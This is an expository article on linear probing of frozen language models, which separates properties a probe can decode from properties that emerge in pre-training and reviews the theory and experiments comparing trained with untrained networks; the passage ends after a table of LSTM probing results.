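# Decodability and Emergence in Linear Probing of Frozen Language Models

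## Linear probes and the two claims they are used for

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of text, such as a word's part of speech, from the internal states of a language model. They keep the model's weights fixed while they train the probe. The method developed in natural language processing and computer vision from about 2015, and it remains a common way to study what neural networks represent.

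A good probe score directly supports the claim that a property is *decodable*, meaning that a linear classifier can recover it from the model's states on examples outside the classifier's training set. Researchers often also want to claim that the model acquired the property in pre-training. That claim needs further evidence, because the probe, the input text and even random weights can produce the same score.

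### From text to hidden states

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called the token embedding, in a table. So the word "child" has the same embedding in every sentence. Many models add a second vector that marks the token's position.

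The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which adds to a token's vector a weighted mix of information from other tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which transforms each token's vector separately. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the resulting vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. In a model that reads from left to right, each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. In "The dog bit the child", the hidden state of "child" can carry information about all five words, but the hidden state of "dog" only about "The dog".

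The weights of the embedding table and the blocks start at random values. During pre-training, developers run the model over a large body of text and adjust the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives a higher probability to each token $x_t$ that actually comes next. In symbols, they reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}; \theta).$$

A language model is trained to predict the next token, without labels marking which words are nouns. If nouns are easy to identify from its hidden states, the model may have learned the category from next-token prediction. Probing is attractive because of this possibility. Before training the probe, researchers freeze the model, which means they stop updating its weights, so that it learns nothing from the probing task.

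### Training and scoring a probe

Part of speech and semantic role are two examples of linguistic properties. A word's part of speech is its grammatical class. In "The dog bit the child", "dog" and "child" are nouns and "bit" is a past-tense verb. Semantic roles describe who did what to whom. Here the dog is the agent, who performs the action, and the child is the patient, who undergoes it. In "The child bit the dog", every word keeps its part of speech, but the child is the agent and the dog is the patient.

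To train a part-of-speech probe, a researcher runs sentences with known tags through the frozen model and stores the hidden state $h$ of each word at a chosen layer. The probe, in the form that Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, use, is

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b).$$

The matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ turn the hidden state into one score $z_j$ for each possible label, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, $p_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_m e^{z_m}$. Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ to raise the probability of the correct label. A linear probe can have many parameters of its own. With hidden states of 768 numbers and the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English, it has 34,605. For a numerical property, such as the latitude of a city, researchers drop the softmax and fit a linear regression.

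They then score the probe on examples that they kept out of its training. Accuracy is the share of examples with the right label. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of what the probe returned that is correct, with recall $R$, the share of the correct answer that it returned:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Suppose the question is "Who did the dog bite?" and the probe selects "bit the child" where the right answer is "the child". Precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. Macro-F1 computes a separate F1 for each label and averages them, so that rare labels count as much as common ones. For regressions the usual score is

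$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction for example $i$ and $\bar{y}$ the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, offer a general definition that covers all of these cases. They fix a model, a layer, a feature and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs. The feature is linearly represented there if some $W$ and $b$ keep the expected error within a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

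$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\ell\left(W h(x) + b,\; y(x)\right)\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the left-hand side is one minus accuracy. The definition is useful because it ties every probing result to a particular model, layer, feature and set of texts. But it has no condition on how the model got its weights, so an untrained network can satisfy it.

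### Decodable and emergent

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) make this distinction explicit in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*. They trained four small transformers on Wikipedia text and tested whether the models had learned semantic roles from next-token prediction alone. They call information decodable if a linear probe can read it from a frozen pre-trained model. This shows only that the information is "somewhere in the model's parameters and inputs together". They reserve the stronger term, emergent from pre-training, for information in the transformer weights that pre-training produced, apart from any embeddings or layers trained on the probing task. As evidence for emergence, they look for a gap over an untrained baseline with the same architecture but random weights in its blocks, and for support from probes on pre-trained hidden states with the embeddings unchanged.

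Information lives in the weights only in the sense that they can hold a way of computing hidden states from which a linear probe can identify the patient of almost any sentence. They do not hold the fact that the child is the patient in a sentence the model has never processed. Emergence is thus a causal claim that the probe would have done worse if the blocks had still been at their random starting values. Decodability involves no such comparison.

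Griffiths and Musolesi's definition is also narrower than the everyday idea that a model "learned" something. Pre-training shapes the token embeddings as well as the transformer blocks. A property that a probe can read from the embeddings alone may therefore depend a good deal on pre-training and still fall outside their definition, which concerns what the blocks do with the embeddings.

This use of "emergent" is mostly unrelated to the better-known one. Since Wei and colleagues wrote about emergent abilities in 2022, the term has often meant capabilities that appear suddenly as models get larger. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of the suddenness comes from the choice of metric. In the sense used here, a property can emerge from pre-training in a single small model, and it can grow smoothly with scale.

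### Where a probe score comes from

At least six things can lead a probe to the right answer about "The dog bit the child", and most real scores reflect several of them.

The crudest is label frequency. In the data that Griffiths and Musolesi used, 55.8% of the answers are themes, a category that includes patients. A probe with $A$ at zero and a large entry for "theme" in $b$ would ignore the hidden state, yet it would label "child" correctly and be right on more than half of such examples.

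A probe also learns from its own labels. If its training set tags "dog" as a noun twenty times, it can store that association in $A$ and reproduce it on the next "dog", so the information that "dog" is a noun comes from the annotators. Hewitt and Liang ask whether the representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has just learned the task. They add that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information about the input. Linear probes have less capacity for this than larger ones, but they can still memorise the labels of individual words.

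Such memorising is possible because the hidden state reveals the identity of the input token. A lookup table that gives each English word its most frequent part-of-speech tag is right about nine times in ten. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, applied the same method to supertags, a harder set of 1,327 labels for a word's place in sentence structure, and it reached 71.6%. Token identity can still be decoded after the first layer. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear classifiers that predict the input token from its hidden state at each depth. Their success falls at some depths, partly recovers in later layers and drops again near the end.

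Pre-trained embeddings, unlike a bare lookup table, encode similarity between words. If "child" never appears in the probe's training set but its embedding lies close to those of "boy" and "girl", the probe will probably still classify it as a noun. Embeddings may even help with roles, since dogs bite children more often than children bite dogs. Some of the information in embeddings is surprisingly specific. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a linear regression on the embeddings of place names, before any transformer block, predicts the places' latitude and longitude with an $R^2$ of about 0.45.

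Embeddings alone do not distinguish "The dog bit the child" from "The child bit the dog", because the embedding table returns the same vectors for both. Griffiths and Musolesi use this pair to argue that a correct answer about roles must draw on the attention layers, where tokens exchange information. The argument rules out the embedding table as the only source, but it does not show that pre-training is necessary, because an untrained transformer has attention layers too. Even with random weights, these layers mix the vectors, so the hidden state of "child" contains some information about "dog" and "bit", and a probe with enough labelled examples can learn which patterns tend to accompany a patient. This pair does not even require mixing if the model adds position vectors to its embeddings, because a probe can then learn that a noun early in a short sentence is usually the agent and a late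 one the patient.

Zhang and Bowman found direct evidence of such mixing in LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. They trained classifiers to name a neighbouring word from a single hidden state, and untrained networks did better on this than any of the trained ones. Their classifiers had a hidden layer and so were not linear, but *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that single-direction probes can also do well on an untrained language model. At step 0, they scored 0.86 to 0.89 on three families of number tasks. The test pairs were new but contained numbers that had appeared in the probes' training pairs, so a probe could learn a value for each number from its token and combine the two without the model comparing them.

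Finally, the correct label may come from the pre-trained blocks. Pre-training may have produced attention layers that connect a noun to its verb and mark its role consistently. A probe on such a model could correctly label "dog" as the agent in "The child was bitten by the dog", where the agent comes last and a rule based on position fails. A claim of emergence is about this source, but a correct label for "child" in the original sentence could also come from any of the other five.

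### Why the two claims are confused

The problem arises partly from comparing probe scores with chance, because five of the sources above can raise a score above chance with no help from the pre-trained blocks. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), for example, probed eight pre-trained models for two properties of geometric constraint problems. For one property, the best macro-F1 in each model was between 0.678 and 0.720, against a chance level of 0.125, and pre-training added 0.174 to 0.220 over random initialisation. For the other, randomly initialised models already reached 0.676 to 0.690, and pre-training added only 0.041 to 0.051. Judged by the pre-trained scores alone, the two properties would have seemed equally good evidence of learning.

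The real contribution of pre-training may be to make information already in the input available to a linear probe, as it did in the same experiment. Without a language model, a flexible non-linear classifier reached about 0.70 on the first property from the numbers in the problem, while a linear classifier reached 0.372 from the same numbers.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this error a mismatch between estimand and claim, where the estimand is the quantity that a measurement estimates. It is one of several errors in interpretability research that the paper compares to a 2009 study, in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparently significant activity in a dead salmon that was shown photographs of people. The paper's example of the mismatch is the linear decodability of a concept, "reported as evidence that the network computes it". On this view, the probe score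 may be accurate and the statistics sound, but the interpretation is wrong. A random-guessing baseline makes this mistake easier because it doesn't separate structure that the model computes from structure that was already in the input.

The two claims are harder to keep apart because researchers commonly say that a model "encodes" a property, which can mean either that a probe can recover it or that training put it there. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), for example, introduces linear probes as a tool for discovering "implicitly encoded information". In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes that a good score is usually taken to mean that the model "has learned information relevant for the property", and notes that terms such as quality, readability and usability often appear without precise definitions. Even Lee and colleagues, who carefully separate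 decodability from whether the model uses the information, call decodability "representation formation", which suggests a learning process that their formula does not test.

Freezing a model keeps its weights from learning the task, but the probe can still learn from its labels and use the words in the input. Freezing is still probably the most persuasive reason for thinking that whatever the probe found was learned earlier, since the model did not change while the probe trained. Griffiths and Musolesi reason this way in their introduction. They say that if the frozen model performs well, role information "was encoded during pre-training", and that if it performs poorly, the model must learn the capability during fine-tuning. Their main "frozen" condition also isn't fully frozen, since they freeze the blocks and the position vectors but train the token embeddings along with the probe.

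Their methods section is stricter than their introduction. In it, they give the two definitions, state that earlier probing work often conflated them, and add an untrained baseline with the same trainable parts. This baseline reached an F1 of 24 to 26%, so the inference in the introduction needs further support.

Inferring from a poor probe score that a model lacks a capability is no safer. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy on the same hidden states rose to 99%.

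Probing researchers have been aware of these issues for years. Some early studies aimed to compare one set of word vectors with another, and needed only decodability. Hewitt and Liang observed in 2019 that probing papers tended to acknowledge the uncertainty about what a score means. By then several baselines were already in use, including the most frequent label, static word embeddings and randomised networks. *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski et al., 2018) introduced ten probing tasks for sentence encoders and included untrained encoders in the comparison. On several tasks, such as identifying which words a sentence contained, the untrained encoders beat many of the trained ones.

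## Why an untrained network can pass a linear probe

Theory explains fairly well why untrained encoders, such as those of Conneau and colleagues, succeed on probes. An untrained network generally keeps all the information in its input, and its random weights can make some of that information easier for a linear classifier to use.

### Pre-training adds no information about the label

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, which measures how far knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a label $T$, such as a part of speech, and a hidden state $R$, it is

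$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

Here $H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log p(t)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows $R$.

The hidden states of a sentence $S$ are a function of that sentence, $f(S)$. By a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, no function of $S$ carries more information about $T$ than $S$ itself:

$$I(T; f(S)) \le I(T; S).$$

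If $f$ never gives two sentences the same hidden states, it has an inverse, and the inequality also applies in the other direction:

$$I(T;S) = I(T; f^{-1}(f(S))) \le I(T; f(S)).$$

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the hidden states of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, contain exactly as much information about syntax as the original text.

They had to assume that different sentences give different hidden states. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) has since proved this for transformers that read from left to right, including untrained ones. If the starting weights come from a continuous random distribution and the activation functions are smooth, then with probability one, any two different texts have different hidden states at their last tokens. Training by gradient descent preserves this property. The researchers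 also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions, and they built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from the hidden states at one layer.

In such a model, the hidden state of "child" in "The dog bit the child" identifies all five words and their order, both before and after pre-training. A probe with unlimited capacity and training data would score the same on the untrained and trained models. Mutual information therefore cannot measure what pre-training contributes.

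Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show that real probes are far from ideal. They trained multi-layer probes for part of speech in eleven languages, on BERT and on fastText, which has one fixed vector per word. Under their assumption, BERT cannot contain less information than a vector for the word alone, but in six of the languages their estimate was lower for BERT than for fastText. In Turkish, the BERT probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty, while the fastText probe left 0.23. They attribute this to how hard it is to learn the right function from a finite training set, and they urge researchers to define "ease of extraction" rigorously.

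### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition that fits this purpose. They fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors and ask how much the best of them gains from the input:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{g \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log g[R](T)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R).$$

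The term $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the lowest loss that a predictor can reach without the input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. For a linear probe, $\mathcal{V}$ contains only softmax classifiers of the form $\mathrm{softmax}(Ah+b)$, and usable information is the most that such a classifier can reduce the loss compared with guessing from label frequencies. For linear regression with a suitable choice of $\mathcal{V}$, it equals $R^2$ times the variance of the target.

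The data-processing inequality does not hold for usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the plain text but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Decrypting the message adds no information in Shannon's sense. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the general point that a feature computed from the input "can only make existing information more usable".

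Suppose a linear probe must predict whether a sentence's noun and verb match in number. Let $a$ be 1 if the noun is plural and 0 if it is singular, let $b$ be the same for the verb, and suppose that all four combinations are equally common. The pair $(a, b)$ determines the label, so their mutual information is one bit. But no line separates $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ from $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, and the linear probe with the lowest log loss gives both labels probability 1/2 for every sentence, so the usable information is zero. Adding the feature $c = \max(0, a+b-1)$, which is 1 only if both words are plural, raises the usable information to one bit, because the score $1 - 2a - 2b + 4c$ is 1 for every match and $-1$ for every mismatch.

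The weights in $c$ need no training. A unit $\max(0, w_1 a + w_2 b + w_0)$ with random weights may be active for some of the four combinations and inactive for others. If it is, giving the probe its output along with $a$ and $b$ almost always makes the label linearly decodable. Random computation can therefore increase usable information, as pre-training can.

### How many words a linear probe can memorise

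A linear probe also gains a great deal simply from having many dimensions. Thomas Cover worked out how much in 1965. Take $N$ vectors in $d$ dimensions, in general position, which means that no $d$ or fewer of them are linearly dependent. Random vectors meet this condition with probability one if $N$ is at least $d$. There are $2^N$ ways to give them binary labels. In the form that *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) states, the number of labellings that a linear classifier without a bias term can reproduce perfectly is

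$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

With four vectors in two dimensions, this gives $2(1+3) = 8$ of the 16 labellings. The proportion is exactly one half whenever $N = 2d$, because the sum then covers half of the binomial coefficients.

Many language models have hidden states with 768 dimensions, and an untrained model gives each word type its own random 768-dimensional embedding (ignoring the splitting of rarer words into pieces). If a researcher labels 1,536 word types by tossing a coin, the probability that a linear probe can reproduce every label is one half. With 1,400 word types the probability is over 99.9%, and with 1,700 it is below one in ten thousand. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) notes that this drop approaches a step at $2d$ word types as the dimension $d$ grows.

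These numbers count word types, so a thousand occurrences of "dog" count as one vector. English has far more than 1,536 word types, but a thousand or so common ones make up well over half of ordinary text, so memorised labels also help on new sentences. A probe can also get most of the labels right when there are too many to get them all right.

Random embeddings do not help a probe classify a word that was not in its training set, because the embeddings of nouns are no closer to each other than to those of verbs. Cover's result concerns fitting the training set, and doing well on new examples requires a pattern that also holds for them. For instance, Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, trained a sentiment probe on GPT-2 with random weights, using only 300 tweets. The probe scored 85.7% on those tweets but 57.8%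 on new ones.

Cover's assumption of general position can also fail. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extend the theory to data on lower-dimensional sets. They find that the capacity is then twice the smallest number of dimensions that any component of the data spans. If the vectors of all word types lay in a 100-dimensional subspace, the capacity would be about 200 types, however many dimensions the hidden states had. Random embeddings span the whole space, so they are unusually well suited to memorising.

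### What random blocks do to the embedding

Most probes read hidden states from higher layers, so the embedding's information has to pass through the transformer blocks. The design of the blocks makes this easy. As Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, set out for GPT-style models, each block adds its output to its input through residual connections. Writing $a^{(l)}$ and $m^{(l)}$ for the attention and feed-forward outputs at layer $l$, the hidden state of a token after $L$ layers is

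$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}\right).$$

The hidden state at the last layer is a sum that still includes the embedding $x^{(0)}$. If the outputs of the random layers are small, the hidden state is close to the embedding, so a probe that can memorise labels from the embedding can also memorise them from the last layer.

Random blocks can change the embedding substantially, depending on the scale of their weights. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) describes a common scheme, based on GPT-2, that draws embeddings and attention weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. Before each attention layer, normalisation rescales the vector so that its entries have a standard deviation of about 1. The first token of a text attends only to itself, so attention multiplies its rescaled vector by two random 768-by-768 matrices. The output has a standard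 deviation of roughly $(\sqrt{768} \times 0.02)^2 \approx 0.31$, more than ten times that of the embedding. For later tokens the output is smaller, because untrained attention averages almost evenly over the preceding tokens and their random vectors partly cancel.

In the first attention layer, the average over the preceding words is close to an unordered list of those words, plus some information about position. A linear probe can learn to pick out particular words from this average.

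In deeper networks, the averaging can make tokens hard to tell apart. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022) proves that without extra scaling, the hidden states of different tokens in an untrained model become more aligned with depth, and point in the same direction in the limit of infinite depth. Multiplying each block's output by a factor of order $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the depth, approximately preserves the hidden states' lengths and the angles between them. According to *Transformers Get Stable* (2024), earlier work found nearly identical token representations after just 12 layers in some untrained models. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) reports that strong enough residual connections prevent this in an untrained BERT.

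Li and colleagues found a related contraction across different texts. They gave an untrained 1.2-billion-parameter model 10,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens. The model had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, yet with one random seed it predicted the same next token for 10.2% of the sequences. This happened because its hidden states clustered around a direction that depended on the seed. The effect was much weaker in a small LLaMA-style model, which predicted no token more than 0.09% of the time.

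A linear probe can compensate for this contraction. The bias $b$ can cancel a component that all hidden states share, and large entries in $A$ can magnify small differences between them. But many researchers penalise large probe weights to prevent overfitting, and a probe trained with this penalty can miss information in an untrained model that a less constrained probe would recover.

### Random features

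Besides preserving and mixing words, an untrained model computes new features through its activation functions, like $c$ in the agreement example, and a wide network computes a great many. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, review work since the 1990s showing that a trained linear readout on top of frozen random layers can approximate a very wide range of functions. They also show that a random one-layer attention network can approximate any function in a broad class if the user supplies suitable prompt vectors. All the information about the target function comes from those vectors, much as it comes from the labels when a researcher trains a probe.

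Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, apply the idea to probing. Suppose that a researcher wants to decode $k$ numerical properties $z_1(x), \dots, z_k(x)$ of an input $x$, and that each of them is an average over random features $\psi_\omega$:

$$z_j(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\left[\beta_j(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)\right], \qquad |\psi_\omega(x)| \le K, \qquad \mathbb{E}_\omega\left[\beta_j(\omega)^2\right] \le R^2.$$

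The coefficients $\beta_j$ describe how to build the property from the features, and $R$ limits their size. It is small for properties that vary smoothly with the input and large for those that change abruptly. Now draw $d$ features independently and collect them in a vector $f_{\mathrm{rand}}(x)$. If

$$d \ge \frac{k K^2 R^2}{\epsilon\,\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ there is a linear map $W$ for which

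$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert W f_{\mathrm{rand}}(x) - z(x) \rVert^2\right] \le \epsilon.$$

The proof replaces the average over all features with an average over the $d$ that were drawn. As with any average of independent samples, the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/d$, and here it is at most $K^2R^2/d$ per property. For one property with $K = R = 1$, a thousand features are enough to keep the squared error within 0.01 with a failure probability of at most 0.1. With $R = 10$, the bound rises to 100,000 features. These are upper bounds on the number needed, so fewer may be enough.

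The proposition guarantees that a good $W$ exists, but training a probe on a limited number of labels may not find it. A real transformer also meets the proposition's conditions only approximately, since the entries of a hidden state all depend on the same lower layers and so are not independent.

Kutluozen and colleagues tested the prediction in a simulation. They drew two hidden variables uniformly between $-1$ and 1, passed them through 256 fixed random cosine functions, and fed the results to a small two-layer network. When the network's weights were random, a linear probe recovered both variables with an $R^2$ close to 1 once the network was about 100 units wide. At that width, the probe's score did not distinguish the random network from one trained to output the variables.

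### Three tests of the representation

In the simulation, the trained and random networks did differ in how much of their activity was related to the two variables. Kutluozen and colleagues propose three diagnostics to detect this kind of difference. These test for what they call a linear world model, in which the chosen properties linearly explain most of the representation's variance.

Reverse predictivity turns the probe around and predicts the representation $f(x)$ from the properties $z(x)$:

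$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\min_{W,\mu}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x) - Wz(x) - \mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x) - \mathbb{E}f\rVert^2}.$$

If two entries of a 768-dimensional representation are the properties themselves and the other 766 are unrelated features with the same variance, an ordinary forward probe scores a perfect 1, while $R^2_{\mathrm{rev}}$ is $2/768$, or about 0.003. In the simulation at a width of 1,024, the trained network reached 0.99 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.78 without it. The random network levelled off near 0.2, although in theory its score should approach zero. The researchers attribute this to finite width. The input may also contribute, because a linear function of the two variables explains 24.5% of the variance of the 256 cosines.

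Even a perfect linear code for a few properties cannot explain more variance than the largest directions of the representation contain. If $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the variances along its principal components and the properties span $r$ dimensions, the ceiling is

$$C_r = \frac{\sum_{i \le r}\lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}.$$

Dividing $R^2_{\mathrm{rev}}$ by $C_r$ makes models with different spectra easier to compare.

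Spectral concentration asks whether the properties occupy the leading directions. With $u_i$ for the $i$-th principal component of the representation, it is the average share of each leading component that is linear in $z$:

$$SC = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} R^2(z \to u_i).$$

The remaining diagnostic tests whether a probe transfers to new conditions. A researcher fits probe weights $w_A$ for a property $z_j$ under condition $A$, then measures the correlation $\rho = \mathrm{corr}(w_A^\top f(x), z_j(x))$ on inputs from condition $B$. If the probe relies on peculiarities of $A$, $\rho$ should be low.

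The empirical evidence comes from vision models. The main test set, SVG-World, consists of computer-drawn scenes in two visual styles, with 12 known coordinates that give the positions of people and animals. The table below shows results on SVG-World and four other image collections for DINOv3-B/16, an image model trained without labels. Each cell gives the result for the pre-trained model first and its untrained baseline second.

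| Images | Forward $R^2$ | $R^2_{\mathrm{rev}}$ | $R^2_{\mathrm{rev}}/C_r$ | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World scenes | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 |
| CelebA photographs of faces | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 | 0.15 / 0.02 |
| MPI3D objects | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 | 0.26 / 0.27 |
| dSprites shapes | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 | 0.08 / 0.41 |
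| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 | 0.26 / 0.24 |

On SVG-World and the photographs, pre-training clearly made the chosen properties more prominent, though their share was still only about 30% of the ceiling. All six vision transformers tested on SVG-World had a higher $R^2_{\mathrm{rev}}$ than their untrained baselines. Transferring probes from one drawing style to the other lowered DINOv3's average correlation from 0.91 to 0.65 with pre-training and from 0.51 to 0.23 without it. The gap after transfer was much smaller for CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, whose correlation across styles was 0.34 with pre-training and 0.31 without.

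In the last three rows, the untrained baseline has the higher $R^2_{\mathrm{rev}}$. These images show a single object in a plain setting, so position, size and colour explain much of the variation in the pixels. On 3D Shapes, the raw pixels have an $R^2_{\mathrm{rev}}$ of 0.84. A random network whose representation stays close to its input can get a similar score without learning anything, so a high score does not prove that a model has a linear world model, let alone that it learned one.

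A low score rules out only a linear code that accounts for most of the variance. A model with a low score could still represent the property faithfully along a curve or in a direction with little variance. Within the DINOv3 family, the larger models had higher forward decoding scores than the smallest (0.914 against 0.855) but a lower $R^2_{\mathrm{rev}}$ (0.169 against 0.257), perhaps because they represent more besides the 12 coordinates.

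The forward scores also depended heavily on the probe's penalty for large weights. The untrained features had 14 to 29 times less variance than the pre-trained ones, so a fixed penalty lowered their scores more. On SVG-World, the untrained DINOv3 scored 0.33 with a fixed penalty and 0.66 with one tuned by cross-validation, while the pre-trained score rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. The gap between the two was therefore more than twice as large with the fixed penalty.

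### Encoding probes for language models

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, use reverse prediction on BERT and on wav2vec2, a speech model. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that reconstructs a model's hidden states from several sets of features at once. Its error is the unexplained variance, $UV = 1 - R^2$. To find the contribution of syntax, for example, they remove the syntactic features, refit the probe and measure how much the error rises:

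$$\Delta_{\mathrm{syntax}} = UV(\text{all features except syntax}) - UV(\text{all features}).$$

Unlike accuracy, this puts different properties on a common scale. In wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but removing the speaker's identity from the encoding probe reduced its performance less than removing the phonetic features did. In a version of the model tuned to recognise speakers, probes could still decode speech sounds from the top layers, but these sounds explained almost none of the variance in those layers.

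For BERT, Shen and colleagues represented words by their fastText vectors and syntax by features such as part of speech, grammatical relation and depth in the sentence's tree. Removing either the word vectors or the syntactic features raised the error, but removing the word vectors raised it more. They conclude that word identity does not fully account for the decodability of syntax.

This is useful evidence that syntactic probes do more than look up words, but it is weaker evidence of learning. The syntactic set also includes each word's position and the sentence's length, and BERT receives position directly through its input vectors. Some of the contribution of "syntax" could therefore appear in an untrained BERT too. The researchers advise caution about ranking feature sets, since a set's measured contribution depends on how many dimensions it has and how rich it is.

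### What remains to be measured

None of these results predicts the score of a particular untrained language model. Cover's formula applies to binary labels on distinct vectors, whereas a part-of-speech probe may have 45 tags and tens of thousands of word types, some of them ambiguous. The random-features bound depends on $R$, which is unknown for a property such as semantic role. Even for simple coordinates in drawings, the outcome varied with the model. An untrained DINOv3 with 768 features scored well below its pre-trained counterpart, while an untrained ResNet-50, an older design with 2,048 features, scored slightly higher than the pre-trained version (0.95 to 0.93). Researchers therefore have to measure the untrained score for each model, property and number of labelled examples.

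## Experiments that compare trained and untrained networks

Researchers have run the same probes on trained and untrained networks since at least 2018, first with recurrent networks and later with transformers. The difference between trained and untrained scores ranges from below zero to more than 20 percentage points, depending on the property, the probe and the number of labels.

### Sentence encoders

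Conneau and colleagues studied encoders that compress a sentence into one vector. They trained three architectures on seven tasks, such as translation and parsing, and also probed an untrained copy of each architecture. The encoders all received the same pre-trained fastText word vectors, so the untrained copies were random only above the word level.

One architecture was an LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions and keeps the highest value in each dimension. The researchers trained one version on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. With a linear probe, the untrained LSTM outscored this version on all ten probing tasks, by 0.9 to 13.5 points. But the trained version did as well or better on each of eleven practical tasks, such as sentiment classification, so the probing scores did not reflect that training had made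 the encoder more useful.

Training on translation from English to German had more varied effects. It raised the linear probe's accuracy from 68.8% to 81.0% on the sequence of main phrases in a sentence, from 84.6% to 89.7% on the number of the subject (singular or plural), and only from 88.7% to 89.1% on the tense of the main verb. Accuracy fell from 88.8% to 56.0% on identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained.

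The gain on tense was probably small because the verbs in a sentence tend to share a tense. The main verb's tense was the most common one in the sentence in 95.2% of the test sentences, and a linear probe on the average of the word vectors scored 87.8%. The subject's grammatical number was the most common one in the sentence in 75.9% of the test sentences, which left more for the encoder to contribute.

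### Recurrent networks with fewer labels

Zhang and Bowman compared four training objectives for LSTMs: language modelling, English–German translation, autoencoding (reproducing the input sentence) and skip-thought (predicting the next sentence). They used the same genre of text for all four and varied the amount from 1 million to 63 million sentences, with a maximum of 5 million for translation. Their untrained LSTM had random word embeddings as well as random weights.

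They probed for each word's part of speech and its supertag. The supertag of "bit" in "The dog bit the child" marks it as a verb that takes one noun phrase on its right and another on its left. They compared the results with the lookup table described earlier, built from the probe's training set, and repeated the experiment with 10% and 1% of the probe's training sentences. The table shows each network's accuracy in per cent at its best LSTM layer. Among the trained models, language models that read in both directions did best.

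| Probe's training data | Property | Lookup table | Untrained LSTM | Best trained LSTM | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Part of speech | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 | 3.2 |
| 100% | Supertag | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 | 7.7 |
| 10% | Part of speech | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 | 5.5 |
| 10% | Supertag | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 13.1 |
| 1% | Part of speech | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 |
| 1% | Supertag | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 | 21.9 |

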